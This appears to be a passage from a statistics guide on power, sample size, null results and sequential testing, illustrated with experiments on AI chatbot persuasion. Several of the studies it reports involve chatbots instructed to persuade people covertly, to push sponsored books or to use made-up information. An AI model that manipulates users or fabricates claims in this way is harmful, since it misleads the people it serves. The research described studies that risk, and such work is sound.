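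The other experiments by Jordan and colleagues are closer to a chatbot study, since each person received only one treatment. In those experiments, asking for people's opinion beforehand reduced the standard error by a median of 41 percent and the effect by about 21 percent. The smaller standard error multiplies the required sample by 0.59², or 0.35, and the smaller effect multiplies it by 1/0.79², or 1.60. Together they multiply it by 0.56, so asking first still reduces the required sample by about 44 percent.

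If asking first weakens the effect by the same 21 percent, it reduces the required sample when 1 − R² is below 0.79², or R² is above about 0.38. At an R² of 0.45, the sample shrinks by only about 12 percent. At the American R² of 0.938, it shrinks about tenfold, compared with sixteenfold if the effect were not weakened.

This correction applies only when a researcher is choosing between asking once and asking twice. Hackenburg and colleagues asked beforehand, so their average effect of 9.4 points already includes any loss. Reducing it again for a study that also asks first would count the loss twice. If the loss in conversations is also 21 percent, the effect without a first question would be about 12 points. This is a guess, because Jordan and colleagues tested short texts and question wordings.

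The bias matters least when the effect is small. A fifth of a 1-point effect is 0.2 points, much less than the standard error of most studies. Jordan and colleagues simulated a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations with about 400 people, and asking first raised the power from 52 to 89 percent despite the bias. With about 1,600 people, power was at least 98 percent with or without the first question, and the estimates without it were on average just as close to the truth. A researcher who wants the exact size of a large effect and can recruit thousands of participants may therefore do better without the first question. The later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends asking twice in "many" applications, whereas the draft's title used the word "most".

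The reason the effects shrink is less clear. Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed since the first question. Half of those whose answers had changed said their opinion had not, which suggests that many people don't remember their first answer well enough to repeat it deliberately. The effect shrank by 54 percent among people who judged their own change correctly and by only 2 percent among the rest. This looks like a desire for consistency, but the treatment influenced who judged correctly, so the two groups are not comparable. Putting more questions between the two ratings did not reduce the shrinkage, and the effects became slightly smaller.

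These experiments can't show how much participants try to please the researchers. In the US election experiment, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could learn little more about the study's purpose from the first question. If some of them changed their rating out of politeness towards the chatbot, adjusting for their baseline rating would not remove the error.

Extra questions may also drive people away. In *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, Diaz and Rossiter (2026) weigh this loss against the gain in precision. Quitting before random assignment only makes the study smaller. With an R² of 0.45, and if asking beforehand doesn't reduce the effect, 45 percent of participants would have to quit at this stage to cancel the gain. Quitting after assignment is a more serious problem, because the two arms may lose different kinds of people.

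### Why before-and-after ratings still need a control group

People who start unusually high or low tend to end up closer to the average, like the person who fell from 80 to 70. When a chatbot's side depends on people's first ratings, a control group removes this drift, called regression to the mean. The drift can cancel out across a whole sample, but it misleads researchers who look separately at people who started high or low.

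Lin and colleagues also asked Canadians how likely they were to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among supporters of Mark Carney who talked to a pro-Carney chatbot, ratings fell by 1.2 points (0.2 to 2.3) for those who had started at 100 and rose by 5.4 (3.0 to 7.8) for those who had started lower. Taken at face value, these results mean that the chatbot made Carney's most committed voters less likely to vote and the others more likely.

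A simpler explanation is that people at 100 can only stay there or go down. Lin and colleagues explain a similar fall in the Polish experiment this way. The same reasoning makes the rise among the others suspect, because some of them will have given a low number by accident.

Comparing people who talked to different chatbots avoids the problem. Across all Carney supporters, those who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot that used facts ended up only 0.45 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the chatbot supporting his opponent, Pierre Poilievre (−1.75 to 2.65). But that comparison includes people who started at 100, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot may have had its own effect. To find out how much of the 5.4-point rise was persuasion, researchers would need a comparison group of Carney supporters who also started below 100 but had a neutral conversation.

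## How many participants does each size of effect require?

The table below shows the sample sizes that the formula N ≈ 31.4σ²/δ² gives for realistic values of the effect and the noise. It uses three standard deviations from the election experiments by Lin and colleagues: the American and Canadian values after baseline adjustment, and the American value without it.

| True effect | σ = 10.5 (US, adjusted) | σ = 18 (Canada, adjusted) | σ = 42 (US, unadjusted) |
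|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 102 | 554 |
| 5 points | 140 | 408 | 2,220 |
| 3 points | 386 | 1,130 | 6,150 |
| 1 point | 3,460 | 10,200 | 55,400 |
| 0.5 points | 13,800 | 40,700 | 222,000 |

*Total participants in two equal arms, for a two-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power. Larger numbers are rounded to three figures.*

The middle column is a reasonable default for policy opinions. The standard errors in Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) imply residual standard deviations of about 15 to 18 points for their British policy questions, if the comparison groups were equal in size. The table gives the number of people who must finish the study. In those experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after random assignment, so a planner should recruit slightly more.

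The smallest entry, 36, is slightly too low because the normal approximation is poor with so few people, and an exact calculation gives 38. A study of that size would also give only a rough estimate of the effect. With 80 percent power, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 70 percent of the planned effect to either side, so a study that planned for a 10-point effect and measured 10 points would have an interval from 3 to 17. Estimating an effect to within 1 point either way takes 15.4σ² people, or about 5,000 when σ is 18, however large the effect is.

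### What the existing experiments could detect

Multiplying a published standard error by 2.80 gives the minimum detectable effect of a finished experiment.

| Comparison | Sample | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, with and without personal information | More than 91,000 conversations | 0.11 | 0.3 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, two versions of GPT-4o | About 10,600 conversations | 0.30 | 0.8 points |
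| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 people | 0.44 | 1.2 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, smallest Qwen model and control | Part of the first experiment | 0.64 | 1.8 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada, chatbots using facts | 766 people | 1.29 | 3.6 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland, chatbots using facts | 523 people | 1.66 | 4.7 points |

All of these experiments were large enough to detect the 9 or 10 points that a good persuader achieves on policy issues against a neutral control, for which a hundred people would often be enough. The American experiment was also much larger than its main result required. That result was a difference of 2.9 points between opposed chatbots, which about 410 people are enough to detect with 80 percent power. Detecting the effect of one of those chatbots against a neutral control, about 1.4 points, would have taken about 1,650 people.

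This research can barely detect effects of 1 point. The Canadian and Polish experiments would have missed them most of the time. Even the 2025 experiments had only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect of their least persuasive model, if its true effect was the 1.2 points they measured.

### Differences between chatbots

Most practical questions are about differences between persuaders. A company may want to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one, and a regulator may want to know whether personal information makes a chatbot more dangerous. With σ = 18, detecting the 0.43-point gain in persuasion from personal information requires about 55,000 participants.

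Hackenburg and colleagues had enough data only because they pooled all of it. They also estimated the benefit separately in 11 sets of conversations, with standard errors from 0.20 to 0.71 points. If the true benefit was 0.43 points in every set, the power of these analyses ranged from about 9 to 58 percent. Four of the 11 estimates were significantly positive and two were slightly below zero, roughly as expected with such low power.

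The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions, so comparing two sets used only a quarter of the conversations. As expected with a quarter of the data, the standard error roughly doubled, from 0.11 to 0.23 points, which was still small enough to detect the 2.3-point advantage of the fact-heavy instructions.

Two chatbots in the same experiment should be compared directly with each other. The effects of the two GPT-4o versions, each measured against the control group, had standard errors of 0.43 and 0.41. Treating these effects as independent gives a standard error of 0.59 for the difference. But both effects use the same control group, whose random error cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other. The direct comparison had a standard error of 0.43. A planner who used 0.59 instead would recruit nearly twice as many people as necessary.

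Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried to rank chatbots from four companies. In their first experiment, with 12,988 people, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 22.4 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20.9, GPT-4.1 by 19.0 and Grok 4 by 18.8. Each estimate had a standard error of 1.3 or 1.4 points, so the standard error of a difference between two chatbots is at most about 1.9 points, and the minimum detectable difference is at most about 5 points.

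The differences between chatbots with adjacent ranks are far too small for such an experiment to rank them reliably. The evidence that Claude models rank first is stronger, because they came first on both issues in this experiment, and a newer version came first in the second experiment.

The second experiment also had uncertainty that recruiting more people can't remove. Chen and colleagues estimated each chatbot's effect separately when it argued for and against a policy, then averaged the two with a method that treats them as examples of a wider range of possible effects. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the standard error of this average was 1.4 points on the minimum wage but 12.1 on immigration, where arguing for and against the policy had very different effects. More participants would make the estimates of those two effects more precise but wouldn't bring the effects closer together. To learn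 whether one chatbot is more persuasive in general, researchers need to test more issues as well as recruit more people.

### Interactions and subgroups

Researchers often ask whether an effect is larger under one condition than another, or for one kind of person than another. This difference between two effects is called an interaction, and detecting it takes four times as many participants as detecting an ordinary effect of the same size.

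To see why, suppose a study tests two training methods and assigns N people to four equal groups, whose chatbots have had neither method, the first, the second or both. Each group has N/4 people, so the variance of its mean is 4σ²/N. The average effect of the first method compares half of all participants with the other half and has the usual standard error, 2σ/√N. The interaction is the first method's effect with the second method minus its effect without it. This calculation adds or subtracts all four means once, so their variances add up to 16σ²/N, and the standard error is

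standard error of an interaction = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. To find the sample size, a planner can look up half the interaction's size in the first table. For example, an interaction of 1 point with σ = 18 requires 40,700 people, the same as an average effect of 0.5 points.

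Hackenburg and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with about 19,300 conversations. One training method taught models to imitate successful conversations, and the other picked the most promising of several drafts. The standard error was 0.22 points for each method's average effect and 0.44 points for their interaction, as the formula predicts. The estimated interaction was −0.26 points (−1.11 to 0.60). The experiment could reliably detect only interactions of 1.2 points or more, about half the 2.3 points that picking among drafts added by itself.

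Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, which increases the required sample size further. If a chatbot moves one half of the population by 10 points and the other half by 5, the average effect is 7.5 points, and with σ = 18 a study needs about 180 people to detect it. Detecting the 5-point difference between the halves requires about 1,630 people, nine times as many. Detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect requires 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

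Uneven subgroups require even more participants. If a share q of the participants belongs to the subgroup, the factor of 4 becomes 1/(q(1−q)), which is about 11 for a subgroup that makes up 10 percent of the sample.

Published tables can make interactions seem to need fewer participants than they do. In the Canadian experiment, when chatbots could use facts, the share of participants who would vote for Pierre Poilievre differed by 9.8 percentage points (6.7 to 12.9) depending on which side the chatbot argued. Telling chatbots to avoid facts reduced this difference by 6.9 points (2.9 to 11.0). The second interval is only about 1.3 times as wide as the first, but the first estimate uses only the half of participants whose chatbots could use facts, so its standard error is already about 1.4 times that of an average over everyone.

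Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, fact-heavy instructions made almost no difference overall, but they raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4 from 18.5 to 19.2 points and lowered that of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7. The interaction, which is the difference between these two changes, is 5.1 points, with a standard error of at most 2.4. That alone would be weak evidence, because this is the pair of models that stands out among six possible pairs. But the same instructions also lowered the effect of GPT-5 in the second experiment, from 20.4 to 11.0 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

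### Effects a month later

If 40 percent of an effect remains after a month, detecting it then requires 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many participants. With σ = 18, detecting an original effect of 10 points requires 102 participants, and detecting the remaining 4 points requires about 640.

This calculation assumes that the noise stays the same, but it grew in the 2025 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. Among people who answered both times, the standard error rose over the month from 0.39 to 0.52 points in one set of conversations and from 0.29 to 0.44 in the other. This is probably because people's opinions also change for other reasons during a month, so the rating before the conversation predicts the later one less well.

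The ratio of the effect to its standard error fell from 22.4 to 6.1 in the first set and from 31.1 to 8.4 in the second. The required number of participants grows with the square of this drop, so it is about 14 times as large in both sets, more than twice the factor of 6.25. The study that needed 102 people would need about 1,400.

Dropout raises the required number further. If 16 percent of participants drop out, as in the American follow-up, a study would have to start with about 1,700 people. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost precision, but not for any bias from uneven dropout.

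Detecting the 0.75-point effect that remained in the American experiment requires about 6,200 returning participants, even with the original residual standard deviation of 10.5. About 7,300 people would have to start for that many to return, and the experiment started with 2,306.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is a choice, its variance depends on how many people make it. If a share p says yes, the variance is p(1−p), which is largest at 50 percent. The number of people needed in each arm is

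n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who say yes in the two arms.

A recent trial of chatbots as shop assistants shows how many people such comparisons require. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. One group of 402 people used an ordinary search engine with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. Another group of 403 talked to a chatbot that put the sponsored book first among its recommendations but described all of them neutrally. Neither group was told which books were sponsored.

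In the search arm 22.4 percent of people chose a sponsored book, and in the chat arm 26.8 percent. The difference of 4.4 points was not significant. With these shares, the formula gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.174 + 0.196) / 0.044² ≈ 1,500

people per arm, or 3,000 altogether. With about 400 per arm, the trial had only about 30 percent power to detect a true difference of 4.4 points, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. Salvi and colleagues had planned for a difference of about 10 points, and their target of 400 per arm is what the formula gives when about half the people say yes.

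The trial was easily large enough for its main question. In a third arm, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored books, and 61.2 percent did, 34 percentage points more than with the neutral chatbot. Detecting a difference that large with 80 percent power requires fewer than 30 people per arm.

The effect of a warning is less certain. When people knew that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book. Detecting a true reduction of 5.7 points would take about 1,170 people per arm. The warned group also took part two weeks after the others finished, so random assignment did not balance the two groups. The result rules out an effect large enough to stop most of the persuasion, but a reduction of several points is quite possible.

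Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, another test is possible that needs fewer participants. If the presentation of the books had no influence, about 20 percent of people would pick a sponsored one by chance. Comparing a single arm with this known percentage avoids the noise of a second arm, so detecting a rise of 4.4 points above 20 percent takes about 650 people instead of 3,000. The neutral chatbot's 26.8 percent was clearly above chance, while the search engine's 22.4 percent was not. But this test measures the influence of each way of presenting the books separately, so it can't show whether a chatbot has more influence than a search engine.

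Asking participants the outcome question before the conversation also reduces the sample needed for yes-or-no outcomes, though less in Canada and Poland than in the United States. For vote choice, the confidence intervals reported by Lin and colleagues imply residual standard deviations of about 16 percentage points in the United States, 22 to 24 in Canada and 24 to 29 in Poland. Detecting a 1-point shift takes about 8,000 people if the standard deviation is 16 points, and about 78,500 if it is 50, the value without adjusting for earlier answers.

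Researchers sometimes convert ratings into a yes-or-no outcome. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then counted any support as 1 and everything else as 0. This makes the result easier to explain but usually reduces power. Suppose opinions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 27 points and an average at the middle of the scale. A shift of 1 point then raises the share of people above the middle by about 1.5 percentage points, so a point on an opinion scale is not interchangeable with a percentage point of support. Detecting this rise takes about 36,000 people, compared with 22,900 for the original ratings.

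### Several comparisons at once

A study with five arms allows ten comparisons between pairs of arms. If the arms don't differ and researchers test every pair at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent level by the number of comparisons. Each of the ten tests then uses a level of 0.5 percent, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. Adding the usual 0.84 and squaring the sum gives 13.3 instead of 7.85, so each arm needs 70 percent more people.

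Salvi and colleagues used a correction that accounts for the correlation between comparisons that share an arm. For five equal arms, this lowers the threshold to about 2.73 and the increase in required participants to about 62 percent. Detecting the 4.4-point difference would then require about 2,400 people per arm instead of 1,500, and the actual trial's power to detect it falls from about 30 percent to about 10 percent. The P value was 0.59 with the correction and would have been about 0.15 without it.

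With a correction for multiple comparisons, the number of people required per arm grows slowly as comparisons are added. Three comparisons require about a third more people per arm than one, and all 171 pairs among 19 chatbots require about two and a half times as many as one. Going from two arms to 19 increases the total by a larger factor than the correction does. With σ = 18, detecting a 2-point difference between two chatbots takes about 2,540 people in total. Nineteen arms of the same size would need about 24,000, and the correction raises this to about 61,000.

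Researchers can avoid much of this increase in sample size by naming one main comparison before they collect data and testing only that one at the full 5 percent significance level. They can still report the other comparisons as hypotheses for later studies to test. Comparing each of the 19 chatbots only with a control group, instead of with one another, reduces the number of tests from 171 to 19.

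### Money and time

Salvi and colleagues paid participants $2 for a study that took a median of 11 minutes. At that rate, participant pay for the studies in the first table ranges from about $70 to more than $440,000. With σ = 18:

| Effect to detect | People | Pay at $2 each | Participants' time at 11 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 102 | $204 | 19 hours |
| 3 points | 1,130 | $2,260 | 207 hours |
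| 1 point | 10,200 | $20,400 | 1,870 hours |
| 0.43 points | 55,000 | $110,000 | 10,100 hours |

These amounts exclude the recruitment website's fees, the cost of running the chatbots and any bonuses. In the book trial, the bonus was either $1 or the price of the book the participant had chosen, and the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The researchers also paid 14 cents to each of the 3,726 people they screened out for not reading e-books regularly, which added about 26 cents per final participant. Repeating the comparison between search and chat with 3,000 people would cost about $6,800 for pay and screening, and bonuses would probably more than double that.

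For the smallest effects, finding enough participants may be harder than paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) collected data from 29,560 participants in about 40 days in the first of their three experiments. At that pace, a study of 55,000 would take about two and a half months, and it would need more people than the 42,357 individuals who took part across all three.

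## What does a null result show, and what does a small study that finds an effect show?

A study may find no significant effect because the effect is absent or tiny, or because the study was too small to detect it. The P value alone can't distinguish these cases. Yet in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald found that more than 72 percent of the abstracts in top economics journals that report an insignificant result present it as showing no meaningful relationship.

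In a 2025 persuasion experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate successful conversations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This added 0.26 points to the persuasive effect, with a P value of 0.230. Interpreting this null result carefully requires knowing how large a gain the experiment could have missed.

The P value is enough to recover the standard error. A two-sided P value of 0.230 leaves 11.5 percent in each tail of the normal distribution, which puts the estimate 1.20 standard errors from zero:

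standard error = 0.26 / 1.20 ≈ 0.22 points

The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain from this kind of fine-tuning runs from −0.16 to 0.68 points. That excludes a gain of 1 point, as well as the 2.3 points that the same models gained from picking the best of several drafts. It does not exclude a gain of 0.43 points, the benefit of personal information. The fine-tuning therefore adds little at most, though other models or training conversations might give a different result.

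If an experiment as small as the Polish one, with a standard error of 1.66 points, had produced the same estimate of 0.26, the 95% confidence interval would have run from −3.0 to 3.5 points. That result would also not be significant, but it would provide almost no evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

The minimum detectable effect, here about 0.6 points, is less useful once the data are in, because it does not depend on the result. If the estimate had been −0.26, the minimum detectable effect would still be about 0.6 points, but the confidence interval would exclude any gain above 0.16.

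Some researchers calculate power after the fact by treating their own estimate as the true effect. For fine-tuning, this gives 22 percent power, but the calculation adds no information beyond the P value, since a P value of 0.230 always gives 22 percent and one of 0.05 always gives 50 percent. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend taking the assumed effect from outside the study.

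Comparing P values can also make two experiments seem to disagree. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied the draft-picking method to commercial models, it changed the effect by −0.08 points in their second experiment (P = 0.864) and by 0.80 points in their third (P < 0.001). The second experiment's standard error was about 0.47 points, so it had about 40 percent power to detect a gain of 0.80. The two estimates do not differ significantly, as they are about 1.7 standard errors apart, and together they give a gain of 0.63 points (P = 0.003).

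### Testing whether an effect is negligible

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers must first decide which effects are too small to matter, for example anything within 1 point of zero. They then try to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least 1 point in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the estimate is significantly below +1, and the other checks whether it is significantly above −1. If both results are significant, researchers treat the effect as practically equivalent to zero.

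Each test can use the full 5 percent significance level because the true effect can't be both above +1 and below −1. Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between those bounds gives the same result.

The required sample follows from the same reasoning as before. Let the bounds be −Δ and +Δ. To pass both tests, the estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside each bound. If the true effect is zero, the estimate can miss on either side, so 80 percent power allows 10 percent of misses on each. The middle 80 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard errors of its centre. Δ must therefore be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, compared with 2.80 for detecting an effect. The square of 2.93 is about 8.56, and four times that gives

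N ≈ 34.3σ²/Δ²

This is 9 percent more than the 31.4σ²/δ² needed to detect an effect of the same size with a two-sided test. With σ = 18, showing that an effect lies within 1 point of zero takes about 11,100 people, compared with 10,200 to detect a 1-point effect. A researcher who only wants to rule out persuasion of 1 point or more can test only the upper bound, which takes about 8,000 people, the same number as detecting a 1-point effect with a one-sided test.

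These numbers assume that the true effect is exactly zero. If the true effect is 0.5 points, showing that it is below 1 point takes about 32,000 people, because the effect is only half a point from that upper bound.

A result can be significant and negligible at the same time, or neither. The 2025 experiments contain an example of each combination:

| Change to the chatbot | Estimate in points | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within ±1 point? |
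|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.26 | −0.10 to 0.62 | No | Yes |
| Personal information | 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.61 | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions to use facts | 2.29 | 1.91 to 2.67 | Yes | No |
| Instructions to use made-up information | −0.73 | −1.58 to 0.12 | No | No |

The last result is inconclusive for bounds of ±1, because it doesn't rule out a loss of more than 1 point. It does make a large gain from fabrication unlikely. But the instructions raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether falsehoods persuade.

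The bounds of ±1 are an illustration. In a real study, researchers should fix the bounds before seeing the data, since almost any null result can be called negligible if they are wide enough. Lakens suggests that researchers who have no better basis use the smallest effect their study can reliably examine. With 100 people per arm, that is 0.41 standard deviations, or about 7.5 points when σ is 18. Researchers could then call an effect negligible even if it was nearly as large as that of a typical persuading chatbot. In persuasion research, it makes more sense to base the bounds on the smallest shift that would matter, then calculate the sample size needed.

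### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Suppose a chatbot has a true effect of 1 point and the standard error is 1.29, as in the Canadian election experiment. The effect is 0.78 standard errors from zero, so the study has about 12 percent power. An estimate must exceed 1.96 × 1.29 = 2.53 points to be significant. Significant estimates are therefore at least 2.5 times the true effect, and average about 3.2 times it.

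Gelman and Carlin call this a type M error, for magnitude, and the average factor the exaggeration ratio. They call a significant estimate in the wrong direction a type S error, for sign. In this example, about 2.6 percent of significant estimates would suggest that the chatbot drives people away from its position. (The real Canadian estimate was 10 points, almost eight standard errors from zero, so the example is no reason to doubt it.)

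Both errors become more common as the sample shrinks. For a true effect of 1 point and σ = 18:

| People | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,200 | 80% | 0.7 points | 1.1 times | Almost none |
| 5,000 | 50% | 1.0 points | 1.4 times | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 14% | 2.2 points | 2.8 times | 1.6% |
| 400 | 9% | 3.5 points | 4.3 times | 7% |
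| 100 | 6% | 7.1 points | 8.5 times | 21% |

Gelman and Carlin applied this reasoning to a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. The P value was 0.035, which implies a standard error of 8.1 points. Since voters rarely change sides during US presidential campaigns, Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. A study with that much noise has 6 percent power to detect a 2-point difference. Its statistically significant estimates would overstate the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24 percent of them would have the wrong sign.

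Exaggerated estimates also lead researchers to make later studies too small. A researcher who plans a study around a published effect of 3.2 points will recruit far too few people to detect a true effect of 1 point, and if the new study does find a statistically significant effect, its estimate will again be too large.

Type S and Type M error rates have to be computed from a guess at the true effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends other tools, including the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he doesn't typically use the Type S and Type M calculations directly, because he wants to avoid summarising results by significance at all. The critical effect size can be computed from the standard error alone, but interpreting it still requires an outside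 guess at the true effect. A critical value of 2.5 points, for example, is alarming only to a reader who suspects that the true effect is nearer 1.

### A small study of chatbots and moral values

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight short scenes were, on a scale from 1 to 9. After four of the ratings they talked for five minutes with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement, and after the other four with one that discussed neutral topics. They then rated each scene again, and 47 of them rated the scenes a third time about two weeks later. Teng and colleagues conclude that chatbots change moral values and that the effects strengthen over time.

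Each person experienced both chatbots, so the main analysis uses one difference per person. The standardised effect, d, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It can be recovered from the t value, which is the average difference divided by its standard error:

d = t/√n

The researchers excluded two outliers and report t = 3.514 for the remaining 51 people, which gives a d of 3.514/√51, or 0.49, but they report a d of 0.181. At the two-week follow-up, t was 2.081 with 45 people, which gives a d of 0.31, but they report 0.413. The effect therefore shrank between the two measurements, although the published values of d increase.

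What went wrong? The average difference at the follow-up was 0.128, and dividing it by 0.31 gives 0.413. The reported figure thus appears to be the standard deviation of the differences, the number by which the researchers should have divided. (This doesn't explain the 0.181.)

The same mistake probably explains the larger values in the paper. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgements, the reported d rose from 1.58 straight after the conversation to 2.27 at the follow-up. If these are standard deviations, the average shifts of 1.25 and 1.48 scale steps correspond to a d of 0.79 and 0.65. These corrected values closely reproduce the published P values, whereas a d of 1.58 or 2.27 would give far smaller ones. For shifts towards leniency, the corrected values are 0.54 and 0.51 among the 26 people in this analysis, and 0.61 and 0.64 among all 47. The corrected values don't suggest that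 the effect grew between the conversation and the follow-up.

The main comparison also treats regression to the mean differently in the chatbot and control conditions. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so regression to the mean counted as persuasion. In the control condition, the researchers averaged upward and downward changes, which lets regression to the mean cancel out.

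Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing persuaded scenes with control scenes that had started on the same side of 5. The immediate effect was still significant in both directions (P = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). But over the next two weeks, ratings of the control scenes that had started above 5 also fell, and their gap from the persuaded scenes narrowed significantly (P = 0.033). The narrowing gap means the effect was shrinking, although the researchers take the stable ratings of the persuaded scenes as evidence of lasting persuasion. They don't report whether the remaining difference was significant.

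Teng and colleagues also treat a null result as proof of no difference. Participants did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently for likeability (P = 0.119) or convincingness (P = 0.434), and from this they conclude that people were unaware of the influence. The interval for likeability runs from about −0.06 to 0.49 standard deviations, so a moderate difference is quite possible. Besides, people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

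With 51 people, a study of this design has at least 80 percent power only if the true d is about 0.4 or more. If the true d is 0.2, power is about 29 percent, and statistically significant estimates would average almost twice the true effect. The immediate d of 0.49 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. This is decent evidence that a chatbot can change moral ratings straight after a conversation, at least among young people in Hong Kong, but the size of the change remains uncertain. The follow-up interval, from about 0.0 to 0.6, is even less informative.

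### How common is low power?

Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected 16,649 hypothesis tests from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies on the same question. They used each meta-analysis's average as a stand-in for the true effect. The median test had about 10 percent power, and only about one in ten had at least 80 percent. The 131 experts in political methodology they surveyed guessed, on average, that 43 percent of tests reached 80 percent power.

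Among the significant results, 15 percent had the opposite sign to the average effect. The median estimate among the others was three times the average, close to the exaggeration in the 1-point example. Some of these differences may be real, since a treatment can have different effects in different places. But published averages are probably inflated too, which would make true power even lower. Even when Arel-Bundock and colleagues multiplied every average effect by five, a third of the tests had less than 50 percent power.

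Power varies widely between research areas, and a substantial minority have median power above 80 percent. The large chatbot experiments also have power above 80 percent when they compare a persuading chatbot with a neutral one, but many of their finer comparisons do not.

With so little power, most published tests should produce null results. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to classify about 100,000 political science articles in *It must be very hard to publish null results*. Of the nearly 40,000 that used statistics, 94 percent reported a significant result in the abstract and 2 percent reported only null results. Only 0.42 percent claimed to rule out a meaningful effect, as an equivalence test can.

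Briggs and colleagues compared this with a simple model. If average power is 25 percent and three quarters of the tested hypotheses are true, about 20 percent of tests should be significant. A study with five independent tests would then have a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of finding only null results. Researchers may abandon such studies, leave the null results out of the abstract or search for an analysis that gives a significant result. Journals may also reject the null results that are submitted, and all of these practices favour exaggerated estimates.

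Abstracts that reported only null results were more common among preregistered studies, whose authors publish their plans in advance, but they were still rare, at 6.3 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all three of their 2025 experiments and reported the fine-tuning result though it was not significant. Their estimates are therefore a safer basis for planning than a striking effect from a single small study.

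## How can a test stay valid when the data are checked continually?

Researchers can easily turn a null result into a significant one by recruiting participants until the P value drops below 0.05. In anonymous surveys cited in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* (Albers, 2019), 56 percent of American psychologists and 45 percent of German ones admitted to having done this at least once. It can seem innocent because the results of an online persuasion experiment arrive over several weeks, and a team that checks them every evening and stops once the effect looks clear probably feels it is saving money.

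All the sample sizes so far assume a fixed-sample test, which is valid only if researchers run it once, at a sample size they chose in advance. Each extra check of the data makes it more likely that the estimate will cross the significance threshold by chance.

### How fast false alarms accumulate

In 1969 the statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked out how often researchers find a significant effect that doesn't exist if they test growing data at the 5 percent level and stop at the first significant result:

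| Equally spaced looks | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

Skovlund (2021), in *Analyser underveis i randomiserte studier*, gives the figures for two and five looks, and Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, those for ten or more. Lakens found the same 14 percent in the textbook chapter *Error control* by simulating 500,000 studies with five looks. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives about 19 percent for five looks, which is the figure for ten.)

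Ten tests on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. The rate for ten looks is lower because each look reuses the data from the previous ones, but it keeps rising with more looks. When a study grows tenfold, nine tenths of its data are new, so the new result correlates only about 0.32 with the old one and is almost a fresh opportunity for a false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper about online product tests, notes that the false-alarm rate reaches 100 percent if there is no limit on the amount of data.

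Switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't automatically solve the problem. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 20 looks at the data and a one-sided significance level of 2.5 percent. The false-alarm rate was 13 to 15 percent, both for repeated P values and for a Bayesian rule that stopped the trial when the probability that the treatment was better exceeded 97.5 percent.

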